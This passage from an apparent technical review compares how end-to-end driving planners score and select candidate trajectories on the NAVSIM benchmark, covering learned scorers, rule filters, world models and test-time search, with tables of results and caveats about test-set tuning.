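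A vocabulary is a fixed generator by design, which makes the following results a good test of scoring. Every version chooses from the same 8,192 trajectories:

| What the scorer learns | NC | DAC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (VADv2) | 97.2 | 89.1 | 76.0 | 80.9 |
| Imitation and the overall PDMS | 97.5 | 88.9 | 74.8 | 80.2 |
| Imitation and separate checks | 97.9 | 91.7 | 77.6 | 83.0 |
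| Same, with tuned weights | 98.1 | 96.1 | 77.8 | 85.7 |
| Same, with progress as an extra label | 98.3 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 86.5 |

Between the first and last rows, the points lost to leaving the road fall from 10.9 to 4.0, and those lost to collisions fall from 2.8 to 1.7. Most of the improvement on road departures comes from tuning the weights, which requires no retraining. Li, Wang and colleagues don't report which scenes they tuned the weights on, so part of that gain could come from fitting the test set. The image network trains along with the scorer, so differences between rows may come from perception as well as scoring.

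Learning the overall PDMS directly was no better than plain imitation. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the score's irregular distribution. Many trajectories score exactly zero, and the network can't learn from a zero alone whether the trajectory hit a van or clipped a kerb.

### Choosing among thousands

Most trajectories in the vocabulary are obviously bad, so a scorer trained on all of them has few close decisions to learn from. DriveSuprim (Yao et al.) uses a first stage that works like Hydra-MDP to cut the 8,192 trajectories to 256. It trains the second stage only on those, so that stage has to learn to distinguish good trajectories from plausible but worse ones.

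Yao and colleagues made two other changes to the training. Only 8 per cent of the human trajectories in NAVSIM turn by more than 30 degrees, so they created extra examples by simulating a rotated car. They joined the images of neighbouring cameras, cut out a window shifted to one side, and rotated the human trajectory to match. They also softened the labels, because one trajectory can be labelled safe and another a few centimetres away unsafe, even though the images may not show which is which. They moved each label towards the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the network, up to a fixed limit.

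*SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the vocabulary denser by separating the car's path from its speed along that path. Memory had been an obstacle to larger vocabularies. Training Hydra-MDP took 23 gigabytes with 8,192 trajectories and 39 with 16,384, and 32,768 didn't fit on a 48-gigabyte processor. SparseDriveV2 combines 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles, which gives 262,144 possible trajectories. The planner first scores the paths and speed profiles separately, for a total of only 1,280 items, then combines the best of each and scores those complete trajectories.

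Scoring path and speed separately can discard a good combination. A path around a parked van may be safe at walking pace and dangerous at any higher speed. If the planner rates that path poorly because most speeds make it dangerous, the slow version never reaches the final stage. SparseDriveV2's final stage accounts for how path and speed interact, but only for combinations that pass the first stage.

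DrivoR generates its own candidates instead of using a vocabulary. According to Li and colleagues' study of frozen planners, it compresses the camera images into a small set of features, which separate networks use to generate and score the candidates. The candidates change as the generator learns, so the simulator has to label new ones throughout training, but the scorer is trained on the kind of trajectory it will later score.

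### What leaderboards leave open

DriveSuprim, SparseDriveV2 and DrivoR all score higher on NAVSIM than the original Hydra-MDP, but they differ from it in more than their scorers. Replacing Hydra-MDP's image network with a larger one raised its PDMS from 86.5 to between 89.9 and 90.3. Combining the scores of three such versions gave 91.0.

*DA-WAM* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison table that shows the same effect in EPDMS. Hydra-MDP++, a later version of Hydra-MDP, scores 81.4 with a small image network and 85.1 with a large one, while DriveSuprim scores 83.1 and 86.0. DriveSuprim therefore leads by 1.7 points when both use the small network and by 0.9 when both use the large one. Switching to the larger network adds 3.7 points to Hydra-MDP++ and 2.9 to DriveSuprim, so it accounts for most of the 4.6-point gap between DriveSuprim's large version and Hydra-MDP++'s small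 one.

The same planner can have different scores in different papers. Sun and colleagues report an EPDMS of 90.1 for SparseDriveV2 with its small image network, but Zhong and colleagues list it at 86.7. The faulty human filter in early evaluation code is a likely cause. DrivoR's PDMS is 93.1 in the same paper and about 94.5 in others. These differences are larger than most gaps between neighbouring planners on the leaderboard.

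### New scorers for frozen planners

Li and colleagues avoided these problems by freezing two planners, DiffusionDrive (20 candidates) and MeanFuser (eight candidates), and training new scorers that use each planner's own image features. Each scorer has nine small networks, one for each part of EPDMS, and combines their predictions using the benchmark's formula. The "plain" scorer below was trained only on the planner's own candidates, while the other was also trained on specially constructed ones. Results for both are averages of three training runs.

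| Planner and choice | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, original | 98.2 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 82.2 | 88.1 |
| Plain scorer | 98.4 | 97.5 | 94.2 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| Scorer with constructed samples | 98.6 | 97.7 | 94.3 | 84.2 | 89.5 |
| MeanFuser, original | 98.6 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| Plain scorer | 98.2 | 98.0 | 93.8 | 84.8 | 89.7 |
| Scorer with constructed samples | 98.3 | 98.3 | 93.7 | 85.1 | 89.9 |

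Better selection cut the points lost to road departures by about 40 per cent for both planners, a reduction of roughly 180 scenes for DiffusionDrive and 160 for MeanFuser.

The results for collisions are much weaker. The points DiffusionDrive lost to collisions fell from 1.8 to 1.4, but MeanFuser's rose from 1.4 to 1.7. Under EPDMS, MeanFuser's collision score was 98.3 both before and after, so the scorer probably made no real difference to its collisions. Both planners also had more near misses and made about two points more progress. The new scorers evidently chose faster trajectories, and part of the gain in PDMS comes from that speed.

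MeanFuser is also a less direct test of selection than DiffusionDrive. The original MeanFuser combines its candidates, so the experiment compares selecting one candidate with combining them.

The constructed samples supply near misses and near failures, which a competent planner rarely produces. Only about 8 to 9 per cent of MeanFuser's training candidates fail the collision check, and a similar share fail the road check. Li and colleagues therefore shifted each recorded human trajectory towards failure in small steps. One version bends sideways until it nearly leaves the road, and three others leave it by between 15 centimetres and 1.4 metres. Another set moves the car forward along its path, so that it stops half a metre short of the vehicle ahead in one version and overlaps it by 0.2, 0.6 or 1 metre in the others.

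These samples raised EPDMS by 0.4 points for DiffusionDrive and 0.3 for MeanFuser, compared with the plain scorer. An equal number of randomly chosen samples added only 0.01 and 0.10, so more training data explains little of the gain. The sideways samples alone produced the whole reduction in road departures. With MeanFuser, the planner picked a trajectory that failed a safety gate in 3.35 per cent of scenes, down from 3.70. Nearly all of this drop, about 40 scenes, came from fewer road departures.

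In total, the new scorers raised EPDMS from 88.3 to 90.1 for DiffusionDrive and from 89.5 to 90.4 for MeanFuser. These gains are about a fifth of the gap between each planner's original score and the best score available from its candidates. Lane-keeping scores fell by 0.8 and 0.7 points, respectively.

### Rule checks on perceived surroundings

A planner can also detect the road and other road users, then apply hand-written rules to those detections instead of learning the checks. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this with a vocabulary of 4,096 trajectories. Adding rule checks based on the network's own perception raised an imitation planner's PDMS from 79.7 to 79.9, while adding learned heads instead raised it to 82.6. The rules can only be as accurate as the detections, but the learned heads can also use image details that the detector discards.

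*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) had much more success with rules, but it also gave the planner an exact map. It starts with DiffusionDrive's highest-ranked trajectory and generates variants that differ by 5 per cent in heading or speed, or by less than a metre sideways. It then adds the second- and third-ranked trajectories, scores all the candidates against the map and the predicted positions of other road users, and follows the safest one.

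The number of scenes with a PDMS of zero fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146. Almost all of the improvement came from scenes in which the car left the road, which fell from 448 to 154. The other zeros, presumably mostly collisions, fell only from 205 to 186. Small variants are well suited to fixing a path that clips a kerb, but they may not change the path enough to avoid a pedestrian. If the car would travel 40 metres in four seconds, a 5 per cent change in speed moves its endpoint by only two metres.

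DriveSafer's results therefore support using a map more than they support rule checks in general. Sural and Rajkumar argue, reasonably, that many automated cars have a map and can locate themselves on it accurately, but the planners DriveSafer competes with on NAVSIM have to infer the road from sensor data. Sural and Rajkumar also retrained the generator with extra penalties for leaving the road, coming close to other road users and sudden movements. They report only the combined effect of retraining and selection, so how much selection contributed is unknown.

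A stricter filter can reduce collisions, at a high price. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HMAD*, project each candidate onto the camera image as a band the width of the car. They discard it if the band overlaps a detected obstacle or crosses out of the drivable area, or if its length is implausible for the car's speed. A learned scorer then picks from what remains. On the warm-up set of a 2025 driving competition, the filter had these effects:

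| | Learned scorer only | With image filter |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 90.8 | 98.7 |
| Drivable area | 82.0 | 91.4 |
| Progress | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| Consistency between successive plans | 80.9 | 53.8 |
| EPDMS | 62.5 | 65.9 |

The filter recovered about 85 per cent of the points lost to collisions, but overall EPDMS rose by only 3.4 points because the car made much less progress and changed its plans more often. A filter that discards any path overlapping an obstacle in the current image also discards paths through a spot that a cyclist will have left by the time the car arrives. A version without the learned scorer reached 50.3, though Wang and colleagues don't specify whether it kept the filter. The complete system scored 44.5 on the competition's private test set, so its results on the warm-up set may not carry over to other scenes.

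### Imagining what each candidate leads to

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change. If it takes the car's planned trajectory as an input, a planner can use it to predict and score a separate future for each candidate. WoTE does this with a bird's-eye view of the scene. Its PDMS is 88.3, almost the same as DiffusionDrive's 88.1 with the same type of image network, but the two planners differ in too many ways to isolate the world model's effect.

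DA-WAM provides a better comparison. It generates 32 candidates and predicts a compact set of features, not an image, for the scene half a second after the car starts to follow each one. Zhong and colleagues trained versions with different inputs to the scorer:

| What the scorer receives | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predicted future | 98.45 | 98.27 | 95.48 | 91.36 | 93.31 |
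| One future shared by all candidates | 99.02 | 98.46 | 96.54 | 88.68 | 92.81 |
| A separate future for each candidate | 98.88 | 98.58 | 96.33 | 90.47 | 93.46 |
| Same, with extra unsafe training samples | 99.11 | 98.88 | 96.81 | 89.97 | 93.68 |

Separate predicted futures raise PDMS by only 0.15 points, but they reduce the points lost to collisions from 1.55 to 1.12. Adding training samples that resemble the human trajectory but are unsafe reduces that loss to 0.89. Road departures fall by about a third over the same rows of the table. PDMS barely changes because the safer versions make less progress. The version with a shared future has the lowest PDMS, although it does better on every safety check in the table than the version with no predicted future.

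A bigger network alone doesn't explain the gain. When the additional part of the network received the current scene instead of a predicted one, the collision score was 98.44, the same as with no future prediction. However, the generator trained along with the scorer, so better candidates may account for some of the gain. DA-WAM takes 37 milliseconds per pass, while DiffusionDrive takes 25 and DrivoR 296 in the same comparison.

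World models can also be systematically too optimistic. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attributes this to the training data. Recorded drives nearly always end safely, so they contain few examples of dangerous situations that end in a crash. The researchers gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, the view from a car half a second before each of 100 real collisions, and instructed them to follow the path the car actually took. Vista predicted a collision in 9 per cent of cases and GEM in 12 per cent. In the other predictions, the car often slowed down despite the instructions, or the vehicle ahead matched its speed so that the gap never closed, and sometimes the other vehicle disappeared.

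The researchers then trained their own model on a roughly equal mix of ordinary driving and real accident videos. It predicted 86 per cent of the collisions. It also predicted collisions in 8 per cent of safe clips from the same video collection, compared with 2 per cent for the other two models. It did so in no more than 1 per cent of clips from an ordinary driving dataset.

In a test of selection, a world model chose between two candidates, one from each of two planners, in 200 NAVSIM scenes selected so that exactly one candidate succeeded. Choosing with Vista gave a PDMS of 63.7 and choosing with the new model gave 78.3, while a perfect choice would have given 95.9. If the failed candidate always scores zero, Vista chose correctly about 66 per cent of the time and the new model about 82 per cent.

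These scenes test how well a model can tell a good candidate from a bad one, but they greatly exaggerate the average benefit, because in ordinary driving both candidates usually succeed and sometimes both fail. If the choice mattered in only 5 per cent of scenes, the new model's lead of 14.6 points would shrink to 0.7. The study also compares the new model only with Vista. A conventional learned scorer such as DrivoR's might do as well without generating a video for each candidate.

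The researchers also recorded six trials in which a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of a slowly driven van. They had each model choose between braking and continuing at ten moments per trial. After the dummy started to cross, the new model chose to brake at all 30 moments, and Vista at nine. Before the crossing, the new model chose to brake unnecessarily at three of 30 moments, each time just before the dummy moved. A person drove the van throughout, so the models' choices did not affect what happened.

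### Switching between plans

A planner that chooses from scratch every cycle can switch back and forth between two plans whose true scores are almost equal, such as passing a cyclist and waiting behind. If the planner ran ten times a second and the scorer's errors were independent from one cycle to the next, the planner would switch about five times a second.

NAVSIM's first version can't detect this. Its comfort check looks at one plan at a time, and both passing smoothly and waiting smoothly stay within the limits. Nearly all the planners in Zhong and colleagues' comparison score 99.8 or more, and even a planner that uses only the car's own motion and no camera scores 100. The second version's extended comfort check (EC) compares successive plans and shows much larger differences, as these results from Li and colleagues' comparison show:

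| Planner | Where its trajectories come from | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | Computes one | 87.2 |
| MeanFuser | Generates a few and combines them | 88.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | Generates 20 | 87.7 |
| DriveSuprim | Vocabulary of 8,192 | 77.0 |
| Hydra-MDP++ | Vocabulary | 70.9 |
| GTRS-Dense | Very dense vocabulary | 55.9 |

The three planners that rank a vocabulary are the least consistent. A likely reason is that a dense vocabulary contains many trajectories with nearly equal scores but different speeds, so a small error can change which one ranks first. Selection doesn't have to cause this problem, since the new scorers for DiffusionDrive and MeanFuser lowered extended comfort (EC) by about a point at most. EC has a weight of 2 out of 16, so GTRS-Dense's EC deficit compared with DiffusionDrive lowers its EPDMS by up to four points.

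DA-WAM tries to prevent switching by re-scoring its candidates:

new score = 0.875 × learned score + 0.125 × consistency with the previous choice.

The second weight equals 2/16, the same as EC's weight in EPDMS. If one candidate matches the previous plan and has a consistency of 1, and another has a consistency of 0, the planner picks the second only if its learned score is more than 14 points higher on a scale of 100. This stops the planner from switching over tiny differences. If a pedestrian steps out and the old plan's score drops sharply, the planner still switches at once. But if the scorer only slightly lowers its rating of a plan that has become dangerous, the consistency bonus can keep the car on that plan.

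The re-ranking needs no extra training, but its effect on comfort and collisions is unknown because Zhong and colleagues don't report results for the same planner with and without it. DA-WAM's extended comfort is in the high seventies, about the same as DriveSuprim's 77.9 with a similarly large image network.

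## What happens when candidates are added or searched for

On NAVSIM, most planners already generate better trajectories than the ones their scorers pick. Engineers can still try to improve the set of candidates by adding more or by using the scorer to search for new ones, but both methods give the scorer more chances to make a mistake.

Rao and colleagues measured this in a controlled test for DriveTTO. They took the 64 highest-ranked trajectories of six planners in every navtest scene and added 960 variations, which changed the endpoint, the shape of the path, the timing or the controls. DrivoR's scorer then picked from the original 64 and from the enlarged set. In a second version of the test, ChainFlow-VLA's scorer had to agree with the choice. The changes in PDMS were:

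| Planner | Best available, after adding 960 | Picked by one scorer, after adding 960 | Two scorers instead of one, on the enlarged set | Picked by two scorers, after adding 960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTRS | +1.47 | −1.49 | +1.77 | +0.36 |
| GTRS | +0.50 | −1.50 | +1.45 | −0.17 |
| Hydra-MDP | +0.49 | −1.75 | +1.85 | +0.04 |
| iPad | +0.36 | −1.88 | +2.34 | +0.08 |
| RAP-DINO | +0.45 | −1.49 | +2.25 | +0.33 |
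| DrivoR | +0.22 | −1.89 | +2.18 | +0.31 |

For every planner, adding candidates improved the set, but the trajectory chosen from it got worse. Requiring a second scorer to agree recovered roughly what was lost. The last column shows that even with two scorers, making the set 16 times as large gained at most 0.36 points, and GTRS did slightly worse.

The test is harsher than ordinary sampling, though. Only 384 of the 960 variations were random. The other 576 came from repeated rounds of sampling that moved towards trajectories DrivoR's scorer rated highly, and the same scorer then made the choice. The scorer therefore probably overrated many of the new candidates.

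### Why a second scorer helps

Under the two-scorer rule, a new trajectory can replace the planner's original choice only if DrivoR's scorer rates it higher and ChainFlow-VLA's doesn't rate it lower. The planner then compares the smaller of each qualifying trajectory's two gains and picks the trajectory for which it is largest. If one trajectory gains 8 points from one scorer and 1 from the other, and another gains 3 from both, the planner picks the second because its smaller gain is 3 rather than 1.

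This rule changes the ranking and also lets each scorer veto a replacement. To separate the two effects, Rao and colleagues compared ranking by the smaller gain with ranking by DrivoR's score alone, requiring both methods to replace the original trajectory with one from the same set. Ranking by the smaller gain scored 1.45 to 2.35 points higher. In another test, they made DrivoR's top-ranked trajectory the only possible replacement and let ChainFlow-VLA's scorer reject it, which added 1.21 to 2.03 points. The two improvements overlap, because adding the veto after ranking by the smaller gain made almost no difference.

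A second scorer is useful only if its errors differ from those of the first. That was likely in this test, because the sampling had exploited the errors of DrivoR's scorer but not those of ChainFlow-VLA's. The full DriveTTO system uses both scorers throughout its search, and there the ranking rule hardly matters. When Rao and colleagues ranked by DrivoR's score at four steps but kept both vetoes, the average score changed by less than 0.01 points.

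### More samples from the same generator

Adding ordinary candidates, which don't target the scorer's errors, seems to be much less risky. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) compares four sizes of candidate set for one planner on navtest:

| Candidates | No at-fault collision | Progress | PDMS | Scenes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 98.3 | 85.4 | 90.6 | 65.0 |
| 128 | 98.7 | 85.1 | 91.2 | 63.1 |
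| 256 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 91.4 | 62.8 |
| 512 | 98.9 | 85.6 | 91.5 | 59.5 |

The points lost to collisions fall from 1.7 to 1.0 at 256 candidates and then stop falling. CLOVER levels off earlier. Ang and colleagues report a PDMS of 93.9 with 32 candidates, 94.5 with 64 and 94.4 with 96. In both cases, changing the number of candidates may have required retraining, which could have changed the generator too.

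In *Vault*, Xing, Ke and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with 64 candidates per scene, then ran it unchanged with up to 1,024. The best candidate's score rose from 98.4 with 64 candidates to 99.0 with 256 and 99.3 with 1,024. Planning time rose only from 82.8 milliseconds with 64 candidates to 91.4 with 1,024, because processing the camera images takes most of the time. Vault's scorer picks trajectories averaging 94.6 from the largest set. Xing and colleagues don't report the scores of its picks from the smaller sets, so it is unclear whether any of the 0.9-point improvement carries over to the trajectories the car would follow.

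A weak scorer can choose poorly even from a small set of trajectories. In *DriveReward* (2026), a vision-language model trained to judge trajectories chose among four per scene, generated by running the planner AdaThinkDrive four times. Its choices improved the score by 0.22 per cent, while perfect choices would have improved it by 3.0 per cent.

### Searching with the scorer

TOAD, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses the scorer to decide where to look for the next candidates. It is based on the cross-entropy method, an optimization technique that needs only the scores of the samples it tries:

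1. Convert the trajectory that the planner picked into controls, meaning an acceleration and a turning rate for each of its eight half-second steps.
2. Draw 64 random control sequences around those controls. The initial spread is half the spread of the planner's own candidates, with a small minimum.
3. Convert each sequence into a trajectory with a simple model of the car's movement, and score it.
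4. Keep the best eight, and calculate the mean and spread of their controls.
5. Draw 64 new sequences from that narrower range and repeat. TOAD runs five rounds for most planners and 100 for those with a vocabulary.
6. Convert the final mean into a trajectory, and drive either that or the original, whichever scores higher.

Suppose the planner picks a trajectory that holds its speed behind a slowing vehicle. In the first round, the samples brake or accelerate by up to 0.5 metres per second squared, and the best eight brake by 0.3 on average. The next round is centred on that average, so its samples can brake harder than any in the first round.

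During the search, TOAD ranks a control sequence u by

J(u) = S(u) − 0.5 ‖u − u₀‖² − 0.05 C(u),

where S is the learned score of the resulting trajectory, u₀ stands for the original controls, and C adds up the squared violations of the comfort limits. The middle term discourages the search from moving far from the planner's choice. Sampling controls instead of positions keeps the trajectories smooth, since randomly chosen positions would often form a zigzag.

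### What TOAD gains and gives up

Xu and colleagues applied TOAD to existing planners without retraining them and used DrivoR's scorer for all of them. The table gives the scores before and after the search. The collision and progress columns come from the second stage of navhard, which uses the synthetic camera views.

| Planner | PDMS, navtest | EPDMS, navhard | No at-fault collision, navhard | Progress, navhard |
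|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 91.7 → 93.4 | 34.7 → 49.8 | 83.6 → 93.0 | 85.4 → 78.4 |
| RAP-DINO | 93.8 → 94.1 | 39.6 → 49.0 | 83.2 → 89.9 | 86.9 → 81.4 |
| Hydra-MDP | 90.9 → 91.7 | 40.9 → 49.7 | 85.2 → 91.4 | 85.2 → 80.1 |
| GTRS-A | 90.4 → 90.9 | 45.4 → 51.7 | 88.1 → 91.2 | 80.8 → 75.7 |
| ZTRS | 86.9 → 89.0 | 48.1 → 49.2 | 91.1 → 92.3 | 63.6 → 67.8 |
| DrivoR | 94.6 → 94.7 | 54.6 → 56.3 | 92.3 → 93.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 |

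On navhard, all six planners collide less, and all except ZTRS make less progress. iPad's point loss from collisions falls by more than half, but its progress score also falls by 7 points. DriveTTO-S, a version of DriveTTO that uses only DrivoR's scorer, has a similar effect. It raises RAP-DINO's EPDMS from 38.6 to 52.6 but lowers its second-stage progress from 88.5 to 77.5.

On navtest, the search made some planners less safe even though their overall scores rose. With it, ZTRS, GTRS-A and Hydra-MDP each left the road in roughly 85 to 110 more of the 12,146 scenes. TOAD ran 100 rounds for these three because they have vocabularies. That may have been too many, since iPad's validation score peaked after five rounds and then declined. ZTRS, Hydra-MDP and a version of GTRS all left the road less often with TOAD than without it when Rao and colleagues ran only ten rounds, starting from a shortlist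 of 64.

These results also overstate what searching adds, because every planner except DrivoR gets a new scorer at the same time. DrivoR keeps its own scorer, so its gains of 1.7 points on navhard and 0.1 on navtest are the fairest measure of the search. Even without searching, DrivoR scores 54.6 on navhard and 94.6 on navtest, higher than any other planner in the table scores with TOAD, so an engineer who has DrivoR's scorer could simply use DrivoR.

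### Re-scoring compared with search

Xu and colleagues also tried re-scoring, which ranks a planner's existing candidates with another planner's scorer. They repeated both methods with scorers from GTRS-A and SparseDriveV2. The EPDMS on navhard was:

| | iPad | Hydra-MDP | DrivoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 34.7 | 40.9 | 54.6 |
| Re-scoring with DrivoR's scorer | 45.6 | 37.3 | – |
| Search with DrivoR's scorer | 49.8 | 49.7 | 56.3 |
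| Re-scoring with GTRS-A's scorer | 34.5 | 40.3 | 38.2 |
| Search with GTRS-A's scorer | 23.9 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Re-scoring with SparseDriveV2's scorer | 30.3 | 9.5 | 39.0 |
| Search with SparseDriveV2's scorer | 34.6 | 29.6 | 40.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that TOAD's gains come from finding new trajectories. The Hydra-MDP results support this, since re-scoring with DrivoR's scorer lowers EPDMS by 3.6 points, while searching raises it by 8.8. For iPad, however, re-scoring alone accounts for 10.9 of the 15.1 points gained.

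Rao and colleagues' results suggest that re-scoring usually matters more, at least on navtest. They used DrivoR's scorer to re-rank the top 64 candidates of five planners, and separately ran DriveTTO-S:

| Planner | Original PDMS | Top 64 re-ranked | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTRS | 87.1 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| GTRS | 90.9 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Hydra-MDP | 90.8 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| iPad | 91.8 | 93.7 | 94.2 |
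| RAP-DINO | 93.8 | 94.1 | 94.6 |

For four of the five planners, re-ranking provides more than three quarters of the improvement. Only RAP-DINO, which was already close to DrivoR's level, gains more from the search than from re-ranking.

Rao and colleagues' figures imply that re-ranking Hydra-MDP's top 64 trajectories with DrivoR's scorer also raised its EPDMS on navhard, from 41 to about 45. Xu and colleagues' re-scoring lowered it from 41 to 37, probably because they re-scored the whole vocabulary of more than 8,000 trajectories. A shortlist contains only trajectories that Hydra-MDP's own scorer also rates highly, so choosing from it already requires some agreement between two scorers.

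### Scorers outside their own candidates

The worst result in Xu and colleagues' comparison is Hydra-MDP's fall from 40.9 to 9.5 when SparseDriveV2's scorer ranked Hydra-MDP's candidates. Each planner uses a different vocabulary, or fixed list of trajectories. When a scorer learns only from a fixed list, training doesn't correct any absurd scores it gives to other trajectories. DrivoR's scorer learned from trajectories that a generator kept changing, and Xu and colleagues think this is why it works in a search.

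GTRS-A's scorer fits this explanation. It shares a vocabulary with Hydra-MDP, and using it to re-score Hydra-MDP's candidates hardly changed the result. With iPad and DrivoR, it worsened the results more when it guided a search than when it only re-scored their candidates. SparseDriveV2's scorer worsened results less in a search than in re-scoring, probably because TOAD's search stays near the planner's original choice, while re-scoring can select any candidate in the set.

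Milder mismatches between scorer and candidates happen within a single planner. DriveSTA uses one scorer for its initial candidates and another for the refined ones. Rao and colleagues swapped the two scorers and kept the candidates fixed. On the initial candidates, the matching scorer's picks averaged 94.42 and the other scorer's averaged 93.86. On the refined candidates, the averages were 94.72 and 93.53. Refinement evidently changes the trajectories enough to lower the average score of a mismatched scorer's picks by about a point.

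*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on nuScenes, another set of recorded drives. Its planner samples 512 trajectories, sorts them into groups with similar speeds and turns, and uses a network to estimate a cost for each trajectory. It blends the controls within each group, giving low-cost trajectories more weight, and follows the blend from the group with the lowest weighted average cost. When the network scored the blends themselves instead, the collision rate rose from 0.07 to 0.15 per cent. Picking the lowest-cost trajectory of the 512 gave a rate of 0.13 per cent.

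One possible reason is that the network learned to score the sampled trajectories, not the blends. Averaging over a group also cancels some of the errors in individual scores. The two methods led to different numbers of collisions even though the direct scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the averages. But collisions are rare in this test, and the difference was only about five of some 6,000 frames, so the result is weak evidence about the size of the effect. It is still a useful warning about scoring modified trajectories.

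### Safeguards against the scorer's mistakes

The simplest safeguard is to stay close to the original plan. On TOAD's validation set, removing the penalty for moving away from that plan lowered EPDMS by 4.5 points for DrivoR and 4.1 for iPad. Sampling a much wider range of turning rates lowered it by 3.1 points for DrivoR and 7.3 for iPad. Starting the search from a standard random distribution instead of the planner's choice reduced iPad's score from 48.5 to 42.7, which was still better than not searching.

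Xu and colleagues combined two more safeguards for unreliable scorers. The search stops when its confidence in the best samples drops below 80 per cent of the initial value, and the car follows the new trajectory only if the planner's own scorer also rates it higher than the original. When the search started from DrivoR's choice, the safeguards raised the EPDMS from 24.7 to 54.2 with GTRS-A's scorer and from 40.1 to 54.8 with SparseDriveV2's. DrivoR scores 54.6 without a search, so the safeguards prevented nearly all the harm from the bad scorers, but the search still brought little or no benefit. Xu and colleagues didn't test the safeguards separately, so most of the improvement might have come from either one.

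Another common safeguard is to compare each new trajectory with the current plan, as TOAD does at the end of its search. This guarantees only that the learned score doesn't fall. DriveTTO makes the comparison throughout, and it scores both trajectories alongside the same other candidates because a trajectory's score can depend on what else is in the set. When Rao and colleagues changed the other candidates, DrivoR's scorer reversed its ranking of the same two trajectories about 5 per cent of the time, and ChainFlow-VLA's did so 7 to 9 per cent of the time.

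### Failures repaired and failures created

An average score can hide new failures in scenes that the original planner handled well, so Rao and colleagues counted both improvements and new failures for the full DriveTTO system. The system starts with the trajectory ChainFlow-VLA chose, looks for better endpoints, and bends existing candidates to reach them. It then makes one version by mixing in other candidates and another by varying the controls, and tries blending the two. In these later steps, a new trajectory replaces the current one only if both scorers predict an improvement.

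ChainFlow-VLA's original choice scored zero in 198 of the 12,146 navtest scenes. The table compares four methods, with counts averaged over three runs. The control search resembles TOAD but uses both scorers and eight rounds. The methods with an early or final check are versions of DriveTTO that use both scorers to compare a trajectory directly with the original choice. "Large losses" are scenes where the score, averaged over three runs, fell by more than 20 points.

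| Method | PDMS | Zeros repaired | New zeros | Final zeros | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 94.88 | 0 | 0 | 198 | 0 |
| Control search | 95.10 | 17 | 1 | 183 | 11 |
| Full DriveTTO | 95.51 | 102 | 41 | 137 | 118 |
| DriveTTO, early check | 95.39 | 52 | 16 | 163 | 52 |
| DriveTTO, final check | 95.06 | 11 | 3 | 191 | 21 |

Full DriveTTO reduced the zero-score rate from 1.63 to 1.13 per cent, and about two thirds of the scenes it repaired scored at least 80. But it created two new failures for every five it repaired. In the 118 scenes with large losses, the average score fell from 92.5 to 40.5. The control search created only about one new failure for every twelve repairs, but it left most of the original failures in place.

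These new failures are hard to prevent because the two scorers could barely distinguish them from repairs. The final check blocked about 90 per cent of the repairs and 92 per cent of the new failures. The early check was somewhat more selective, blocking about half of the repairs and 60 per cent of the new failures. A developer who considers a new failure worse than an old one might prefer the early check, even though it leaves more zeros overall.

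Xu and colleagues also found that, across DrivoR, Hydra-MDP and iPad, TOAD lowered scores compared with no search in 18 to 28 per cent of navtest scenes and 21 to 35 per cent of navhard scenes. Most of these drops were small losses of progress. Scores fell by more than 10 points in 2 to 4 per cent of navtest scenes and 5 to 17 per cent of navhard scenes, often because the car left the road in a narrow space or followed another vehicle too closely.

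### Computing time

A five-round TOAD search adds 1.9 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A100 processor if the planner and the scorer share image features. A hundred rounds take 20.4 milliseconds. If the scorer comes from another planner, it has to process the images itself, which takes about another 100 milliseconds, the whole cycle of a planner that runs ten times a second.

Xu and colleagues also compared TOAD with gradient ascent, which changes the controls in whatever direction raises the learned score fastest. Gradient ascent improved DrivoR's EPDMS by 0.5 points, compared with 1.7 for TOAD, and added 99.7 milliseconds. They believe it got stuck at trajectories that no small change could improve.

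DriveTTO is slower than Rao and colleagues' ten-round version of TOAD. With image features already computed, DriveTTO's single-scorer version took 154 to 185 milliseconds per search on an H20 processor, compared with 40 to 49 for TOAD. The full DriveTTO system took a median of 1.31 seconds to process the images and search. A car moving at 10 metres per second would travel 13 metres in that time, so the full system is still too slow for a car that has to react immediately.

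### Tuning on the test scenes

Rao and colleagues chose DriveTTO's settings using scenes from the evaluation data, so the reported gains may partly come from fitting the settings to those scenes. Their confidence intervals don't account for this. They say the results need confirmation on independent recordings.

TOAD has a smaller problem of the same kind. Xu and colleagues chose its settings on a warm-up set that overlaps with navhard, with the approval of the benchmark's authors. This set has 16 original scenes and 204 synthetic views, arranged in eight groups. Rao and colleagues later compared the methods on it:

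| Method | EPDMS on the warm-up set |
|---|---|
| DrivoR, no search | 61.6 |
| DriveTTO-S | 60.3 |
| Full DriveTTO | 57.9 |
| TOAD | 56.5 |

Every search did worse than DrivoR's original choice, including TOAD on the scenes used to tune it. On all of navhard, the same TOAD trajectories scored about a point higher than DrivoR, and eight groups are too few to outweigh that gain. But a loss of five points shows that the benefit of a search can depend heavily on which scenes are tested.

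## Simulated driving in which the chosen trajectory is carried out

NAVSIM scores a four-second plan without a car carrying it out. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out its plan and then plans again from wherever it ends up. It may correct a bad choice a moment later, or a slightly bad choice may lead it into a scene where no candidate trajectory is good. Few closed-loop experiments with camera input change only the selection step, and those that do are small or limited in other ways.

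### Driving every candidate

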